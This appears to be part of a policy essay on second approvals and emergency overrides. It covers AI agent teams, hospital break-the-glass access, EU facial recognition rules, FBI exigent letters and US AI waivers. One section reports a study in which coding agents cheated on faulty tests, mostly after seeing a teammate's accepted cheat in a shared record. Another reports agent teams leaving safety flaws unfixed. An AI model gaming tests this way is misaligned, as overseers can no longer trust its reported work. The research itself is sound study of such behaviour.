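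Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap, whether each coder had a reviewer, coders reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everything. Repeating all three arrangements with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably close it either.

Naming one agent as safety lead worked much better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file in it. Neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety nor telling them to refer concerns to the manager had the same effect. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught, averaged across the models, was about 26 points higher with a safety lead than with the basic team, 15 points higher with a written safety specification from the manager, and 32 points higher with both. The combination was the most reliable remedy,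 although with one model it only partly closed the gap on the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, in which people (or here agents) who would act on a problem when alone leave it to others when in a group. Agents in the basic teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients and less likely to fix it if they did. Once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours, a single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4.

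This kind of analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and it relied on another Claude model to identify them in the transcripts. The link was also weaker on the news task. But the explanation fits the safety lead's success and resembles what happened to the less experienced nurses. The agents' restraint was not unreasonable, either. Developers train agents to stay within their assigned task, and a coder who rewrites everyone else's files uninvited can be dangerous too, so someone needs to have the job of checking the work as a whole.

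#### Cheating that spreads through the record

An AI reviewer can do its job almost perfectly and still fail to protect a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the answer the test expected, and the instructions forbade this. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test.

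When agents running on an OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. If the record held only honest work, 4% did. Adding a line saying that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the submitted code. It approved 1 of 172 cheats. The record marked nearly all of these cheats as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them there later cheated too. The rejected code may have given those agents a method they would not otherwise have tried.

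A mistaken approval therefore does more harm than the one action it lets through if other agents can read it as a precedent. A company that shows its agents a log of past decisions to teach them what is allowed should probably leave out the details of rejected requests. Warnings also help, especially early ones. After an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted.

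Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models copy cheats most may depend on the setting. Earlier Claude models were also the ones that let patient safety decline in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments he planted the first cheat himself. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

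### Making a second approval count

The experiments suggest that a second approver needs three things: information that doesn't come from the requester, no stake in the request, and personal responsibility for the decision. Approvers in companies often meet none of these conditions. A typical approver reads the requester's summary, works on the same project to the same deadline, and knows that somebody else will probably test the change later.

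Separate information is the easiest to arrange. When the engineer asks at 3 a.m. to switch off the monitor, the approval screen can show the colleague the monitor's last four alarms and have them judge whether the alarms look false before it displays the engineer's reason. The colleague may still be wrong, but the engineer's reason won't have influenced that judgment. If an AI system prepares the summary for both of them, they again share a source of errors.

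Separate incentives mean that the approver should not benefit from approving the request. As in the case of the dishonest engineer at Google, it helps if the system chooses the approver, ideally from outside the requester's team, even if that person has somewhat less expertise.

A specific reviewer has to be responsible for the check. Two reviewers who each assume the other has checked the dangerous part may be worse than one who knows nobody else will check it. If a company wants two, as Amazon did for its critical retail systems, it can ask each to answer the same specific question in writing, such as how many customers the change could affect, before seeing the other's answer. The responsible reviewer also needs the authority to stop the change, as the safety lead had in the AI teams. An AI agent can hold this role inside a team of agents, but a person still has to answer for what the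 team does.

A company can measure how much protection a second reviewer adds. It can plant harmless faults in a small share of requests, as Anthropic did, and have two reviewers judge each one separately. If each reviewer misses 40 of 200 planted faults and 24 of those are the same, the pair lets through 12% of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. If they had only 8 misses in common, their misses would be independent. The test also shows whether the reviewers are too tired or rushed to be worth asking, which can't be learned from records of completed approvals.

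## Hospital records: an emergency override that became routine

A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have no time to wait for anyone's approval. *Are you using the My Health Record 'break glass' function appropriately?* (Haysom, 2021) gives the example of a driver who arrives at an emergency department unconscious after a car accident. Staff know the driver's name from a licence, but the hospital has no earlier records, and the driver has put access restrictions on their national health record. That record might list an allergy or a medicine that would change the treatment.

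Hospitals let staff override the limits on access to electronic records, usually through an emergency exception called "break-the-glass". *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) warns that blocking legitimate access can worsen a patient's condition and even lead to death. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to hospital records, contrasts hospitals, which allow access in cases of doubt, with railway signalling and nuclear plants, which refuse it.

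Staff can have too much access and too little at the same time. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers. In it, 17.6% admitted reading patients' records at least once without a proper professional reason, and 26.5% said that missing access had kept them from doing some of their work.

### A warning, a reason and a weekly email

Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues (2010), in *From Legislation to Practice*, describe an override at Hospital S. João in Porto, Portugal. A 2005 law restricts who may see genetic information, and the hospital authorised 11 doctors to read reports that contain it. Since May 2009, any other doctor who tries to open one has gone through these steps:

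1. The system warns the doctor that they aren't authorised to see the report and that opening it has consequences.
2. The doctor either turns back or gives a reason, which they can pick from a short list or write themselves.
3. If they give a reason, the report opens immediately.
4. The system logs the attempt, including the reason, even if the doctor turned back.
5. Once a week, the doctor's superior receives a summary by email and can ask for a justification or start disciplinary action.

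Nobody has to approve the override, so it delays a doctor with a real emergency by only a few seconds. The friction comes from having to state a reason and knowing that a superior will hear about it.

In the first 15 weeks, doctors outside the authorised group tried to open genetic reports 385 times. They went ahead 208 times and turned back 177 times (46%), which is impressive for a warning that doesn't block access. We can't assume that everyone who turned back was snooping. Farinha and colleagues note that some users may have mistaken the warning for a software error and tried several times in a row. Others may have needed the report and felt intimidated.

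The reasons people gave for overriding were less useful than the warning. Half of those who went ahead chose the ready-made answer that they urgently needed the information, from which a superior could learn almost nothing. Another 18% answered that they ought to belong to the authorised group. If they were right, they had to override because the hospital had drawn up its list badly. Farinha and colleagues left the question of whether superiors followed up the emails properly to future research.

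American hospitals use much the same design. According to the American Medical Association, a user must enter extra authentication information and a specific business reason before opening a restricted chart, and security or compliance staff monitor each access.

### What the Norwegian logs showed

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides. They found that staff used overrides too often, and in too many parts of the organisation, for them to count as exceptions. They judged that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible, because it was huge and the reasons recorded for overrides were often preset or uninformative.

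This research seems to be the source of the often-repeated claim that staff overrode the limits on about half of 100,000 patient records in a single month. The figure is roughly right but easy to misread as a count of emergencies. Norwegian hospitals have one override for emergencies and another for ordinary work that the access rules don't provide for, such as answering a letter about a patient who went home last month. Hystad, who takes the counts from Røstad's later doctoral thesis, reports 54,096 uses of the ordinary override at eight hospitals in one month and only 67 uses of the emergency one.

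Hystad also reports that staff used the ordinary override in 17% of all record openings. This is compatible with half of all patients being affected, since staff open most records several times and a single override is enough for a patient to count as affected. The figure of 54,096 is probably the number of patients, not overrides. If it were 17% of all openings, there would have been about 318,000 openings, and 67 would be 0.02% of them. Hystad gives 0.07%, which matches 67 out of about 100,000 patients. There would then have been more than 54,096 overrides.

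Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway introduced more flexible access rules in October 2012. According to figures Hystad obtained, staff used an override 33,577 times in August and September 2013, and only 180 of these uses were for emergencies.

Most of the other overrides look like office work. The most common reason was internal control or quality assurance (10,031 uses), followed by enquiries from another clinician treating the patient (6,733), finishing paperwork after a visit (4,844) and requests for documents from public bodies, lawyers and insurers (4,375). Multiplying the average number of overrides per person in each job by the number of people who hold that job suggests that secretaries and administrative officers made about half of the overrides and senior doctors about a tenth.

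But the stated reasons may not be accurate. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, an internal project found that a third of the heaviest override users didn't consciously choose among the reasons on the list. About half of the 17 heavy users it interviewed found the override irritating, and the others said you get used to it. Hystad's panel of staff complained that the list often lacked the real reason, so even a conscientious secretary sometimes had to pick a wrong one.

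### How many reviewers a hospital would need

After-the-fact review is supposed to make up for the missing approval, so the design depends on someone having time to read the log. The number of full-time reviewers needed is

(overrides per week × minutes per review) / (60 × hours of reviewing per person per week)

Sørlandet had about 550 overrides a day, or 3,850 a week. A reviewer might need 10 minutes to find out why a secretary opened a record and perhaps send a question. At that rate, reviewing every override would take about 21 people, each spending 30 hours a week on reviews. Reviewing only the emergency overrides, about 3 a day, would take one person three and a half hours a week.

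If a hospital cut each review to one minute, about two people could do them all. But in that time a reviewer could see only that someone picked "quality assurance" from a list, and a person snooping through records would pick the same option.

Random sampling doesn't help much either. Suppose one override in 200 is improper and the hospital reviews 2% of all overrides, which takes about 13 hours a week. A reviewer would come across an improper one about every two and a half weeks, after reading some 200 proper ones, and might well have stopped paying attention by then. If an employee used the override five times to look up a neighbour, the hospital would have a complete record of it, but the chance that anyone reviewed even one of the five would be less than 10%.

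For *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails* (2013), Cruz-Correia, Boldt and colleagues interviewed the people in charge of computing at several Portuguese hospitals. All said they consulted their audit logs very rarely or never, and they didn't consider it their duty to check who was looking at patients' data. Each hospital had an estimated 21 information systems on average, and the interviewees were sure of only one that kept such a log. One hospital had switched off the logging in its laboratory system.

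Software can narrow the search. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, a program scored about 7.3 million record openings against eight suspicious patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and clinic managers followed up 29. That is a manageable number, but Hystad doesn't report how many of the 29 were improper, and nobody knows how many improper openings scored low.

Fabbri and LeFevre (2012), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, take the opposite approach. Their system looks for a clinical reason for each record opening and removes those it can explain, leaving fewer for the compliance officer to read. For example, it might remove the entry when a cancer nurse opens a cancer patient's record. But it could also remove the entry if the patient were the nurse's neighbour and the nurse were only curious. A large institution still needs some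 filter. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) analysed 8 million record openings from a single week.

### An email the same night

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) provides the best evidence that reading the log changes behaviour. From January to July 2018, a monitoring system at a large American medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened the record of a patient they weren't treating and had no permission to see. The centre picked 219 of them at random and emailed them that night. The email told them that they had been identified as having opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

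Of the 219 people who got the email, 4 (2%) committed another violation before the end of July, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who didn't get it. Those 90 people committed 326 further violations, more than a quarter of them within 10 days of the first.

This is a very large effect for one email, and it didn't depend on actual punishment, since the centre postponed all disciplinary action until after the trial. Recipients presumably feared punishment, but they had learned only that someone was watching and had noticed within hours.

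The trial took place at only one centre and has other weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues write that they selected employees randomly but call the trial "nonrandomized", without explaining the contradiction. Their description of the statistics includes a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that evidently belongs to another study, which suggests careless editing. Culbertson works for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 40%, but another hospital without a commercial interest should repeat the trial.

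Of the 326 repeat violations in the group without an email, 313 involved the same patient as the first violation. So the email mainly kept employees from going back to a record they had already seen, perhaps that of a relative or a colleague. The other 13 are too few to tell whether it also made employees less likely to snoop on somebody new. The email also came too late to prevent the first violation.

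The centre could send warnings the same night because its system flagged only about two new offenders a day. Later checks confirmed that every flagged access was a real breach. If the centre had emailed users after each of the 550 daily overrides, most recipients would have been secretaries doing their jobs, and they would soon have learned to delete the message.

### Fixing the rules behind the overrides

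A high override rate therefore mostly means that the normal permissions fit the work badly. Norwegian staff needed an override for one in six record openings, which is too many for emergencies to explain. Most of those openings were for legitimate tasks that the rules had left out, and a log sorted by job and reason shows which tasks they were.

Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the informative reasons in this way. Hystad lists six recurring needs that Røstad found in the logs, including referrals, outpatient visits, requests from patients or relatives, and patients who were in the ward but had been registered incorrectly, so the system blocked access to their records. Changing the access rules will not fix those registration errors.

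At Sørlandet, the five most common reasons accounted for 87% of overrides. If normal permissions covered all of those tasks, about 74 overrides a day would remain, and the hospital would need three reviewers instead of 21. If each remaining review took less time because the odd cases stood out, perhaps two would be enough.

*Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (Røstad, 2009) concluded that hospitals should tailor access to the process of care, because a patient's route through a hospital is unpredictable and crosses departments. Under the Norwegian standard for patient records, when a surgeon books a check-up for a year after an operation, the booking gives the doctor who carries it out access to the information the surgeon marked as necessary. Similarly, a hospital could open a record to a secretary when an insurer's request arrives and close it once the secretary has answered.

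This proved hard at Sørlandet, where staff still used 16,000 overrides a month under new rules based on that standard. The supplier had added several of Røstad's recurring needs to the system, but only as reasons on the override menu. This made the log somewhat more informative, but staff still had to use the override. Staff on Hystad's panel ranked the lack of suitable automatic permissions as their biggest problem.

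A hospital could also eliminate overrides by letting all staff see every record, but that would remove the protection. Sørlandet moved partway towards this when it gave staff wider access than it had planned, partly because they found the overrides cumbersome. In another survey that Hystad cites, 52% of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital agreed at least partly that they could see confidential information about patients for whom they had no responsibility. A hospital should therefore track how many records each employee can open without needing to, as well as how often staff override the limits. IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, similarly holds that checking logs does not excuse a care provider from analysing what access its staff need before granting it.

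Nurses can also override automated medicine cabinets to take out a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, cites several studies that found frequent non-urgent overrides. One proposed remedy was for doctors to write prescriptions on time so that nurses wouldn't need to bypass the pharmacist. A sterner warning on the cabinet's screen would not have fixed late prescribing.

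### Would stricter overrides endanger patients?

Doctors may object that any tightening of the override will eventually delay somebody's treatment. This is a good argument against requiring a second person's approval in an emergency, and probably against long forms. It is much weaker against reviewing the override afterwards, which doesn't delay the doctor. Porto's doctors got their reports immediately, and the email in the American trial arrived after the employee had seen the record.

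Review can also harm patients by making staff afraid to open records. In the survey of 395 Norwegian staff, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would log it. At Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them in this way. Sørlandet's staff complained that using the override made them feel mistrusted and as if they were doing something illegal. These self-reports don't show that any patient was harmed, but they suggest that logging and review also deter some staff who have a legitimate reason to read a record.

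Fewer overrides would ease this, since staff would no longer have to justify routine work. The wording of the follow-up also matters. The American email was worded almost as an accusation, and because all of its recipients had broken the rules, the trial doesn't show how an innocent doctor would react. After an emergency override, a hospital would do better to send a short question, or to check first whether the patient was in the emergency department at the time and write only if they weren't. Doctors who have had a few emergency overrides cleared without fuss have less reason to hesitate over the next one.

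The reviews also have to be prompt and cover every override. Google's security team can examine every grant of access to its most critical services because such requests are rare. Norwegian rules require hospitals to follow up each emergency override as a deviation from normal procedure, which is realistic at three a day. A hospital could also require each review within a few days, while the doctor still remembers the case, much as some laws set a deadline for authorising urgent action afterwards.

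It also helps to put the override only on records that need it. In Australia's national system, most patients have set no restrictions, according to the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, so a doctor can usually read the record without an override. *Myth or fact?* (Henry, 2025) reports that some American organisations instead require break-the-glass for all patients. The feature can keep employees from snooping on colleagues treated at their own hospital, but American privacy law doesn't require hospitals to apply it even to all employees' records, according to the AMA. If every chart opens with the same warning, staff will click through it dozens of times a day, and the log will fill with the kind of entries that nobody in Norway could review.

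## Emergency exceptions in law: live facial recognition, AI waivers and FBI letters

A doctor who overrides the limits on a patient's record needs nobody's approval, and Norwegian hospitals had no realistic way of checking most overrides afterwards. Lawmakers have tried a stricter rule for the police, who may act first in an emergency but must then convince an outside authority that they were entitled to. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies this rule to live facial recognition. The FBI used a much looser version to obtain telephone records between 2003 and 2006, with bad results. American agencies can also waive their safeguards for AI systems, including weapons, under rules that are stricter than the FBI's but looser than the EU's.

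### Live facial recognition in the EU

A live facial recognition system compares people passing a camera with a list of people the police are looking for, and alerts an officer when two faces look alike. The AI Act, published as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, bans the police from using such systems in public places, with three exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls them narrow. They allow the police to:

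- search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them. Even there, the police normally need advance permission for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding.

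Suppose a child disappears from a railway station at 11 p.m. and a witness saw a stranger lead her onto a train. If the police can't get permission in time, the urgent procedure works like this:

1. The police decide that they can't wait. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, it must be "effectively and objectively impossible" to get permission first, so it isn't enough that asking would be inconvenient.
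2. They start the search and limit it to the absolute minimum. Here that might mean looking for one child's face, at the stations on one line, for one night.
3. They request permission without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest, and explain why they could not ask earlier.
4. If the authority refuses, they stop at once and delete the data they collected, along with the results.

Article 5(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, contains the same 24-hour limit and duty to stop. The article is binding by itself, unlike a recital, which explains a law's articles.

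How often the police can use this procedure depends partly on how easily they can reach a judge. They will almost always be able to get advance permission if a duty judge answers the telephone all night and decides within half an hour, whereas every evening search could qualify for the exception in a country whose courts close at five o'clock. A government could therefore widen the exception without changing the law, by not paying for judges to work at night.

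The authority also judges the request with hindsight. Few judges will want to rule that the police should not have looked if the cameras found the child. Refusing is easy when the search found nobody, but by then there is little left to protect. The police should therefore record the time and their reasons before the search starts, so that the authority can judge the request on what they knew then.

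Deletion also can't undo an arrest or make officers forget what they learned. If a match leads to an arrest at 2 a.m. and the authority refuses permission at noon, the suspect has already spent ten hours in custody. The Commission's recital bars decisions that harm someone legally if they are based only on the system's output, so the police would need other evidence to hold the suspect. The Act doesn't settle whether a court may use evidence officers found by following up the match.

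### Two people to confirm a match

Very few people who walk past a police facial recognition camera are on the watchlist, so even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 100,000 people pass in a day and one of them is wanted. If the system wrongly flags one in 10,000 people and has a 90% chance of recognising the wanted person, the police can expect about 10 false alerts and 0.9 true ones, so only about 8% of alerts are correct.

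Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires a form of multi-party authorisation. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because a second person who tends to make the same mistakes as the first will stop far fewer false alerts. Requiring a second person also means that more true matches are missed. If each person recognises a true match 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 81% of true matches.

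The rule covers searches of recorded footage as well as live cameras. It doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A legislature has to decide that requiring two people is excessive before this exemption applies. Police and border forces are the most likely users of such systems, and a wrong match can put someone in a cell overnight or lose them their place in the asylum queue. It's odd that the check may be weakest for the people a mistake would harm most.

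The two rules also start to apply at different times. The ban and its urgent procedure have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. The two-person rule is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The requirements for this group of systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. So as of December 2026, police in a country with the necessary national law can already use the urgent procedure, but the Act does not yet require anyone in the EU to have two people confirm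 a match.

### Will the exception swallow the rule?

The European Parliament backed a full ban on live facial recognition in June 2023 but accepted exceptions in negotiations that December, as Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* (2024) recounts. National governments had wanted to keep the technology available to their police.

Critics expect the exceptions to become normal practice. A city can't install cameras and matching software in the first hour of a kidnapping, so a police force that wants to use the urgent procedure has to build the system beforehand, and will then be under pressure to use what it has paid for. The police also decide for themselves whether a case is urgent, at least for the first day, and a busy force might have an abduction, a missing person or a wanted suspect in its area most of the time.

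Supporters can answer that a total ban would clearly harm people like the child in the station example. She gets further away every hour, and officers watching the screens by eye will probably miss her. Supporters can also point out that an outside authority reviews every urgent use within days, which never happened with the overrides in Norwegian hospitals. That seems a good answer to the claim that the police will invent emergencies, provided they submit the requests. It's less convincing against the worry about cameras, because a judge who reviews one search at a time has no say over how many cameras the city has installed.

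*AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much Ado About Nothing?* (2024), a legal analysis in Verfassungsblog, describes a different way round the ban. The Act prohibits live identification but not searches of recorded footage. For those searches, the police will have 48 hours to request permission instead of 24, and they won't need permission to make a first identification of a suspect from objective facts about the crime. Even these looser rules don't apply until December 2027. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so the police can't escape the ban by waiting a minute. But a search the next morning probably counts as retrospective, even though it makes little difference to someone who attended a demonstration whether the police identified them that day or the next.

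In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law aimed at banning Pride marches and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a march is not one of the serious crimes listed in the EU AI Act, so identifying marchers live would break the Act. It is much less clear whether the police would break it by matching photographs later.

Little public evidence exists so far about the urgent procedure. The Act should eventually produce some, because the police must notify two national regulators of each use, and these regulators report to the Commission every year. The most useful figure would be the share of urgent searches that authorities later refused, though a refusal rate near zero could mean either that the police choose their cases well or that the authorities approve everything.

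### The FBI's exigent letters

Better evidence comes from an American case in which officials promised to do the paperwork later. The FBI normally needed a subpoena or a national security letter to get a customer's call records from a telephone company. A national security letter is a written demand in which a senior official certifies that the records are relevant to an authorised national security investigation. The law also let companies hand over records voluntarily if they believed someone was in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

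The FBI's Communications Analysis Unit sent companies "exigent letters" instead of using either route. In them, the unit stated that there was an emergency and asked for the records at once. It typically added that the FBI had already submitted subpoenas to federal prosecutors, who would serve them as soon as possible. The unit sent 722 of these letters from March 2003 to November 2006, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010).

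In many cases there was no emergency, and nobody had asked prosecutors for a subpoena. The FBI issued national security letters for some requests weeks or months later, and other requests never received any legal paperwork. The wording came from the FBI's New York office, which had used similar letters after the September 2001 attacks. An official named Rogers did not ask the FBI's national security lawyers whether the letters were suitable for other investigations.

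The phone companies could have objected, but they worked closely with the unit. Under contracts signed in 2003 and 2004, three of them placed employees in the unit's office to answer requests quickly, so an agent who wanted records could walk over and ask. The companies were also paid for this service, which gave them little reason to question an emergency.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that most of the letters also left out the dates of the calls the FBI wanted, so an agent interested in one week could receive months of someone's call records. In one leak investigation, the FBI obtained the telephone records of reporters at the Washington Post and the New York Times without the Justice Department approval required for journalists' records. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, apologised to the editors of both newspapers in 2008.

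In 2006, officials tried to complete the missing paperwork with "blanket" national security letters, each covering many earlier requests. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reported that an FBI lawyer who obtained four of these letters in November 2006 raised concerns about them. The FBI already had the records by then, so the officials signing the letters were looking for a justification that fitted what the unit had already done, rather than deciding whether to request anything.

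The FBI later concluded that it had to purge the records for hundreds of telephone numbers because it had no relevant national security investigation open when it requested them and, years later, still could not connect the numbers to one. Deletion is also the remedy in the AI Act, but here it came years late instead of within days, and agents could search the records in the meantime.

Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told a House subcommittee that the investigation grew out of two earlier reports by his office. According to the Daily Herald's *Inspector General*, the 2010 report called the use of informal requests an "egregious breakdown" in the FBI's responsibility to follow communications privacy law. An FBI spokesman replied that the report found no deliberate attempt to get records that staff knew they weren't entitled to, and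 that no employee obtained records without a legitimate investigative interest.

The FBI's reply is a weak defence, though it may well be mostly right about motives. Agents who honestly believed they were fighting terrorism still collected records on people with no connection to an open case, and only an outside investigation established how many. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, Joseph Billy, who ran the FBI's counterterrorism division, told investigators that "there was never a timeout period to any of this" in which somebody could check compliance. In April 2007, Billy still didn't know about another improper method the unit had used, in which phone companies told the FBI about activity on "hot numbers".

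Volume doesn't explain the failure either. If a lawyer had spent two hours on each of the 722 letters, the reviews would have taken about 32 hours a month over the 45 months, which is less than one full-time job. Unlike hospitals with hundreds of overrides a day, the FBI could have reviewed every exigent letter, but it didn't give anyone the task.

### Waivers for the American government's AI

American civilian agencies have a different kind of exception, which an official must approve in advance. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether somebody receives a benefit. Before using such a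 system, an agency must test it and assess its impact. The agency must also monitor it, train the system's operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

Only the agency's Chief AI Officer may waive one of these requirements, and they may not delegate the decision. As OMB lays out the process, the officer has to:

1. assess the risks of the particular system in its particular setting;
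2. determine in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations;
3. report the waiver's scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days;
4. publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows;
5. certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it if conditions change significantly.

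The waiver process leaves a much better record than the exigent letters did. An agency with no active waivers must say so publicly, so it can't hide one by publishing nothing. The yearly certification also makes someone reconsider each waiver, though the memo has no provision for a waiver to lapse if the officer forgets to certify it.

The main weakness is that the memo lets Chief AI Officers grant waivers while also making them responsible for promoting AI in their agencies. An officer may therefore have to judge whether a safeguard is an unacceptable obstacle to a project they championed. OMB learns of a waiver only after it is granted, and the memo gives it no explicit power to overturn one. The word "unacceptable" is also vague. The National Archives sets itself a stricter standard, allowing waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

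An agency can also avoid the safeguards without a waiver by deciding that its system isn't high-impact. The memo lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, but an official can rebut the presumption by writing to the Chief AI Officer. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 inventory, and another 110 that agencies presumed were high-impact but then ruled were not. Many of those rulings may be correct, since a system can be used in a sensitive field without driving any decisions. But such a ruling exempts a system from every safeguard, while a waiver lifts only the ones it names. Agencies must publish summaries of these rulings too, but they only have to send them to OMB if it asks.

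Deadlines make reclassification more tempting because an agency can rewrite a system's description much faster than it can test the system. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and found that some had complied, others had reclassified systems or still had work to finish, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely.

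The memo still appears to be in force. No later memo seems to have replaced it, and OMB relied on it for its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), which requires agencies to provide information about their waivers. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its safeguards.

### Urgent military need

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development. Two of them and a third, different official must approve the weapons again before the armed forces field them. The officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and that the design makes failures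 unlikely.

Any of the officials involved in the directive's senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent need, require written reasons, set an expiry date for the waiver or require a later review. A reviewer who couldn't persuade the other two could presumably request a waiver instead. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

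It's hard to see why the exception needs to be so open. The directive already exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, where seconds matter. The exception therefore mostly covers decisions to develop or field a new weapon, which take weeks at least. That should leave time to write a page of reasons and set an end date.

For years, outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had used the waiver. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The publication noted that this could mean either that no weapon had qualified or that the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. A public count of waivers would have shown which was true.

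Congress has since added part of what the directive lacks by requiring the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and estimate how long it will last, and may include a classified annex. The committees don't report to the Deputy Secretary who granted the waiver. They can't cancel it directly, but they can question officials and withhold money.

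The directive may soon change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) described the senior review and its waiver as current in March. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would protect American and allied personnel from the risks of such a quick revision (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The 90 days ended in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text, including the waiver, seems to remain in force.

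### The parts of a sound exception

The four arrangements differ on five points.

| | EU live facial recognition | FBI exigent letters | M-25-21 waivers | Directive 3000.09 waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Advance permission is objectively impossible | The agent states that there is an emergency | Compliance raises overall risk or unacceptably obstructs critical work | "Urgent military need", with no definition |
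| Scope | The absolute minimum necessary | Listed telephone numbers, usually without dates | Named requirements for one system | The whole senior review |
| Deadline | Request within 24 hours | None | Report within 30 days, certify yearly | Notify Congress within 30 days |
| Outside reviewer | Judge or independent authority | None | OMB, with no explicit veto | Congress, with no direct veto |
| If the reviewer objects | Stop and delete | No set consequence | No set consequence | No set consequence |

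The trigger for an emergency exception should be a fact that somebody else can check later, such as "the duty judge did not answer at 11:10 or 11:25." "Urgent" is an opinion, and agents working on terrorism will consider nearly everything urgent. The scope should say what the exception covers and when it ends, because an emergency rarely justifies more than a small part of what people could take while nobody is checking. The FBI could have added a start and end date to each exigent letter in a few seconds.

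The reviewer needs a deadline as much as the person who acted does. Article 5(3) gives the police 24 hours to request authorisation but sets no time limit for the authority to answer, so unless national law adds one, a search could continue for days while the request is pending. A late refusal is also less useful, because by then the police have most of what they wanted.

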